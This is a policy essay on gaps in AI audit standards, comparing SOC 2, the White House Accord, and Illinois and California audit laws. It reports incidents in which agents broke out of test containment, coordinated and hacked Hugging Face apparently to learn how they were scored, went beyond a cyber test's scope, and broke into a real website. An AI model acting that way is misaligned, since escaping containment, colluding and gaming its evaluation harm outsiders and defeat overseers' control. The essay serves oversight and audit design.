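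Some of this flexibility is sensible, because a payroll service and an AI developer need different controls. The longer kind of SOC 2 report also covers how controls worked over several months and describes each test and its result. An insurer who signed a confidentiality agreement and read the whole report could spot the missing servers, but most people see only a badge on the company's website.

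SOC 2 also has a useful rule about suppliers. A company that rents servers from a cloud provider may leave the provider's controls out of the examination, but its description must disclose this and specify the controls it assumes the provider has. AI auditors could copy this rule. The safeguard auditor would then have to write "We assume that the filters work the same way in other harnesses", and the insurer would know to ask about that assumption.

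Replacing specialised procedures with a single standard wouldn't eliminate gaps in what audits cover. SOC 2 has one set of criteria and one form of opinion, but it still has gaps because each company sets the scope of its own audit.

### A risk that came from testing

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of containment during the company's internal evaluations and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

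Procedures for separate kinds of test could easily miss a danger like this, because the harm came from running the test, and the people following them would be judging what the test revealed about the model. A capability auditor would ask whether the agents had cheated and adjust the score. Someone studying the model's behaviour would record the attack as evidence about its tendencies. A safeguard auditor would test the filters on the public product, which is a different system.

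Rules for outside auditors would not have applied directly, because OpenAI was running the evaluation itself. An audit standard could require auditors to examine how a company contains its own tests, but a duty to contain them would have to come from company policy, a law or some other criteria.

The investigation also raised a question about independence. California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to run a model from the same family as the attackers. METR may have had no better option, but an investigator who relies on a developer's model could miss anything that model fails to detect in related models. A general standard should therefore require auditors to disclose free resources as well as fees.

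Outside testers had similar problems that month. OpenAI (2026) disclosed two incidents in August, both separate from the one at Hugging Face. During its cyber test with internet access, AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's scope. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. AISI had named the networks that the agents were allowed to attack, but had not explained what they were permitted to do on the open internet. It noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour.

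In the other incident, Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Irregular had also given a fictional target a name that turned out to belong to a real website, and a model broke into that site, apparently believing it was part of the exercise. Clearer instructions might have prevented the events at AISI, but Irregular's instructions were already clear and were wrong. A single rule such as "isolate the test" or "explain the limits" would have dealt with only one of these mistakes.

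OpenAI said it would review what it expects of outside testers. Its list mixes duties that apply to any kind of test with details that apply only to some.

| Expectation under review | Where a layered standard could put it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying higher-risk evaluations and agreeing on their scope | General text | Any test might hurt people; a laboratory trial could injure a participant |
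| Reporting and escalating incidents | General text | The people affected need a prompt warning whatever the method |
| Conditions for stopping a test | A duty in the general text, with triggers in each procedure | An unexpected connection might stop a cyber test, and an injury might stop a trial |
| Requests for internet access or weaker safeguards | Procedures for tests that use them | The benefit depends on what the test is meant to measure |
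| Isolation, handling of passwords and keys, and monitoring | One technical text for every test of AI agents | Capability and behaviour tests use much the same software |

If the technical rules appeared only in the procedure for capability tests, an evaluator studying behaviour could overlook them. If they were in the general text, people running a trial with novices would have to read rules on network isolation that don't apply to them.

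A developer should not have the final say on these expectations. OpenAI has good reasons to ask why a tester wants internet access, but a company could call a test "higher-risk" because it feared the result. The general text should require the auditor to report any important test the company refused, along with the company's reason.

### What the White House Accord leaves open

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, sets out four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its wording, and Stan lists the dates the companies agreed to in December.

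| Layer | What the company promises | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that models do not hack systems | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
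| External auditor or evaluator | To have an outsider assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" | Hire the auditor by 31 December |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January |

The phrase "operating as intended" has the same problem as SOC 2, because the company decides what it intends. If the invented company designed its filters to stop only crude requests, and they do, an auditor could report that the filters work. An auditor with this brief might also have no reason to report that a control was never built.

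The companies later committed to a different job for the auditor. According to CNA, they agreed in December to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". One company could keep that promise by hiring a firm to inspect its alarm logs, and another by hiring a laboratory to attack its model.

It is also unclear whether the Accord covers a company's own tests. The promise to monitor models refers to "training and deployment" and doesn't mention evaluation, which is when the agents attacked Hugging Face. The promise to stop models from hacking isn't worded to apply only at particular stages, so a careful auditor would include tests, but a company that wanted a narrow contract could argue for leaving them out.

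The Accord has other gaps, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. It doesn't specify auditors' qualifications, what independence requires, how auditors should test, or what they must report and publish. No federal agency supervises it, and there is no penalty for breaking it, although President Trump called it "morally binding". Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the government's AI task force, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Verification would help officials detect a dishonest report, but they would still need to know what a complete audit contains.

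The companies have promised to meet regularly to write standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that this could raise antitrust concerns and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination on the pace of AI development. An audit standard from an independent body would avoid some of that risk and stop the companies from setting the terms of their own audits.

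Desai, whose firm sells accredited AI audits, worries most about scope and independence. If an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and reports favourably, customers may mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system. If the evaluator finds a serious weakness, the company may dispute it or press for a narrower scope. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of methods and conflicts of interest, independent checks on quality, and reports that state what the auditor left out. These rules would probably bring work to firms like hers, but the SOC 2 examples suggest her concern about scope is sound. The rules would show readers more of what an audit left out, but they wouldn't stop a company from limiting its scope.

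One reason to keep the Accord general is that, as the National Law Review analysis argues, detailed technical rules could quickly become obsolete, while a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may last much longer. This is persuasive for token budgets. It is a weaker reason to leave out who may act as an auditor, whether that auditor may have designed the controls, or which risks the audit has to cover, since a page of general commitments could have included all three.

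### What state laws require of auditors

Illinois has gone further than the Accord. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July, requires every frontier developer with revenue above $500 million to have an independent audit each year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent requirement in California or New York. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer first qualifies, but DLA Piper (2026) also distinguishes Illinois by its audit rules.

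California regulates the auditors instead. Under two laws signed in September, companies can decide whether to hire an auditor, but the auditor will have to register with the state. The table compares the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* with California's laws, as described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* and *SB 813* (both 2026) and Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

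| | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to hire an auditor | Every year from 2028 | None |
| Subject of the audit | Compliance with all the rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, and the company's internal controls | Controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law |
| Who may do it | A third party with demonstrated competence and experience of using experts in frontier safety | Registered auditors only, from 2029; the state will also designate expert "independent verification organizations" |
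| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result | No interest or relationship likely to impair objectivity, and no reviewing one's own earlier work |
| Report | Compliance, deviations, controls, methods, conflicts of interest and the lead auditor's signature | Scope, objectives, results, remedies and a signed statement that the audit followed the law |
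| Who receives it | The company, which must publish a redacted copy within 30 days | The company |

California's governor has since ordered the state to bring some of its deadlines forward by about a year, according to Mondaq.

The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean their rules for auditing financial statements, and frontier AI has no equivalent. If nobody writes one by 2028, each auditor will have to decide what the law means, while developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

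Illinois limits a company's choice of scope. The company's safety framework has to cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased weights and risks from using models internally. An auditor who checks compliance with the whole section can't leave out the security of the weights, although a SOC 2 accountant may. But because the company writes the framework, it might keep to it while promising little on any of the ten topics.

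The law might also not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A company has to describe how it manages such risks from internal use, which plausibly includes its own tests. If the company concluded that a breakout from a test could not do that much harm, the auditor might have no legal basis to object.

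California's definition of an audit leaves a different gap. It covers assessments of internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law, according to the statutory wording in GovBuddy's *SB 813*. A laboratory that only ran the trial with novices might not be conducting a "covered AI audit", and so might not have to register or meet the independence rules. The legislature also weakened one of those rules. An earlier version of the registration bill would have stopped auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the official summary of the enacted version mentions a ban only during the audit.

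Industry groups object to both states' approaches. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations", WTOP News reports. The Business Software Alliance warned that California's rules could add to fragmentation while national and international standards are still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Good specialised procedures would answer much of TechNet's complaint, because auditors would rely less on their own opinion. There would also be less fragmentation if both states accepted the same procedures.

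### Closing the gaps

The simplest remedy is to make the auditor examine the scope before accepting the work. Patrick Sullivan, of the compliance firm A-LIGN, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that AI audits noticeably lack a clear description of the "target of evaluation". The general text could require a coverage map listing the serious ways the company's AI could cause harm. For each one, the auditor would record which procedure covers it, in which setup, and which checks that procedure relies on others to have done. The map for the invented company would have shown that no procedure covered the setup "filters on, stronger harness".

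ISAE 3000 lets auditors judge how much a company's omissions matter. A stricter rule would require the auditor to disclose the omissions and refuse the engagement if they would make the report misleading. This rule would still depend on auditors being willing to turn down a fee they want.

A lead auditor who is responsible for the whole audit would have a stronger reason to look for gaps. The Illinois law requires a lead auditor to sign the report, and under ISAE 3000 the audit firm remains responsible for work by outside experts. An auditor who had to sign a conclusion about both the model's ability and its filters would probably notice that the two teams testing them had used different harnesses.

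Combining the results would still be hard. Brown told Fathom that auditors of AI agents often have to test small components separately and then judge whether the total is probably safe, which he called "just really difficult". Liability is also largely unsettled when a system passes an evaluation and later causes harm. An auditor who might have to pay for anything the team missed has a good reason to insist on a narrow scope. A rule that makes one auditor answerable could therefore widen the gaps it is meant to close, unless the law limits liability for careful work or insurers cover that liability. Brown wants specialist insurance for auditors, and Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, has called for legal protection for independent evaluators.

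Mandatory coverage is the most direct way to limit a company's choice of scope. A standard could list risks that every frontier audit must address, much as Illinois lists the topics that a safety framework must cover. Auditors would then have less time for each risk. Suppose they examined all ten areas in the earlier example but found only 80% of the faults. About 43% of companies would get a clean report, and roughly 20% of those would have a serious fault. That share is far lower than the 65% that results when companies choose six areas and auditors examine them perfectly.

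The list should consist of questions, so that auditors can change their methods as models improve. In Fathom's article, Chowdhury similarly distinguishes between requiring an exact test and requiring an evaluation to achieve specific goals. For the invented company, the questions might include whether the filters work in every setup customers can buy, whether staff use versions without filters, and whether the company's own tests could harm outsiders. Smaller developers could answer fewer questions if their models posed less risk, which would address Desai's concern that expensive audits would exclude them.

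Any such list will omit risks that its writers didn't foresee. For example, few people would have included a mass break-in by agents trying to learn how they were scored. The coverage map should therefore have an open section for unlisted risks, and auditors should report new ones to whoever maintains the standard. A permanent board like the one Manheim and colleagues propose could then add a question about a new risk within weeks, and add the detailed procedure once evaluators know how to write it.
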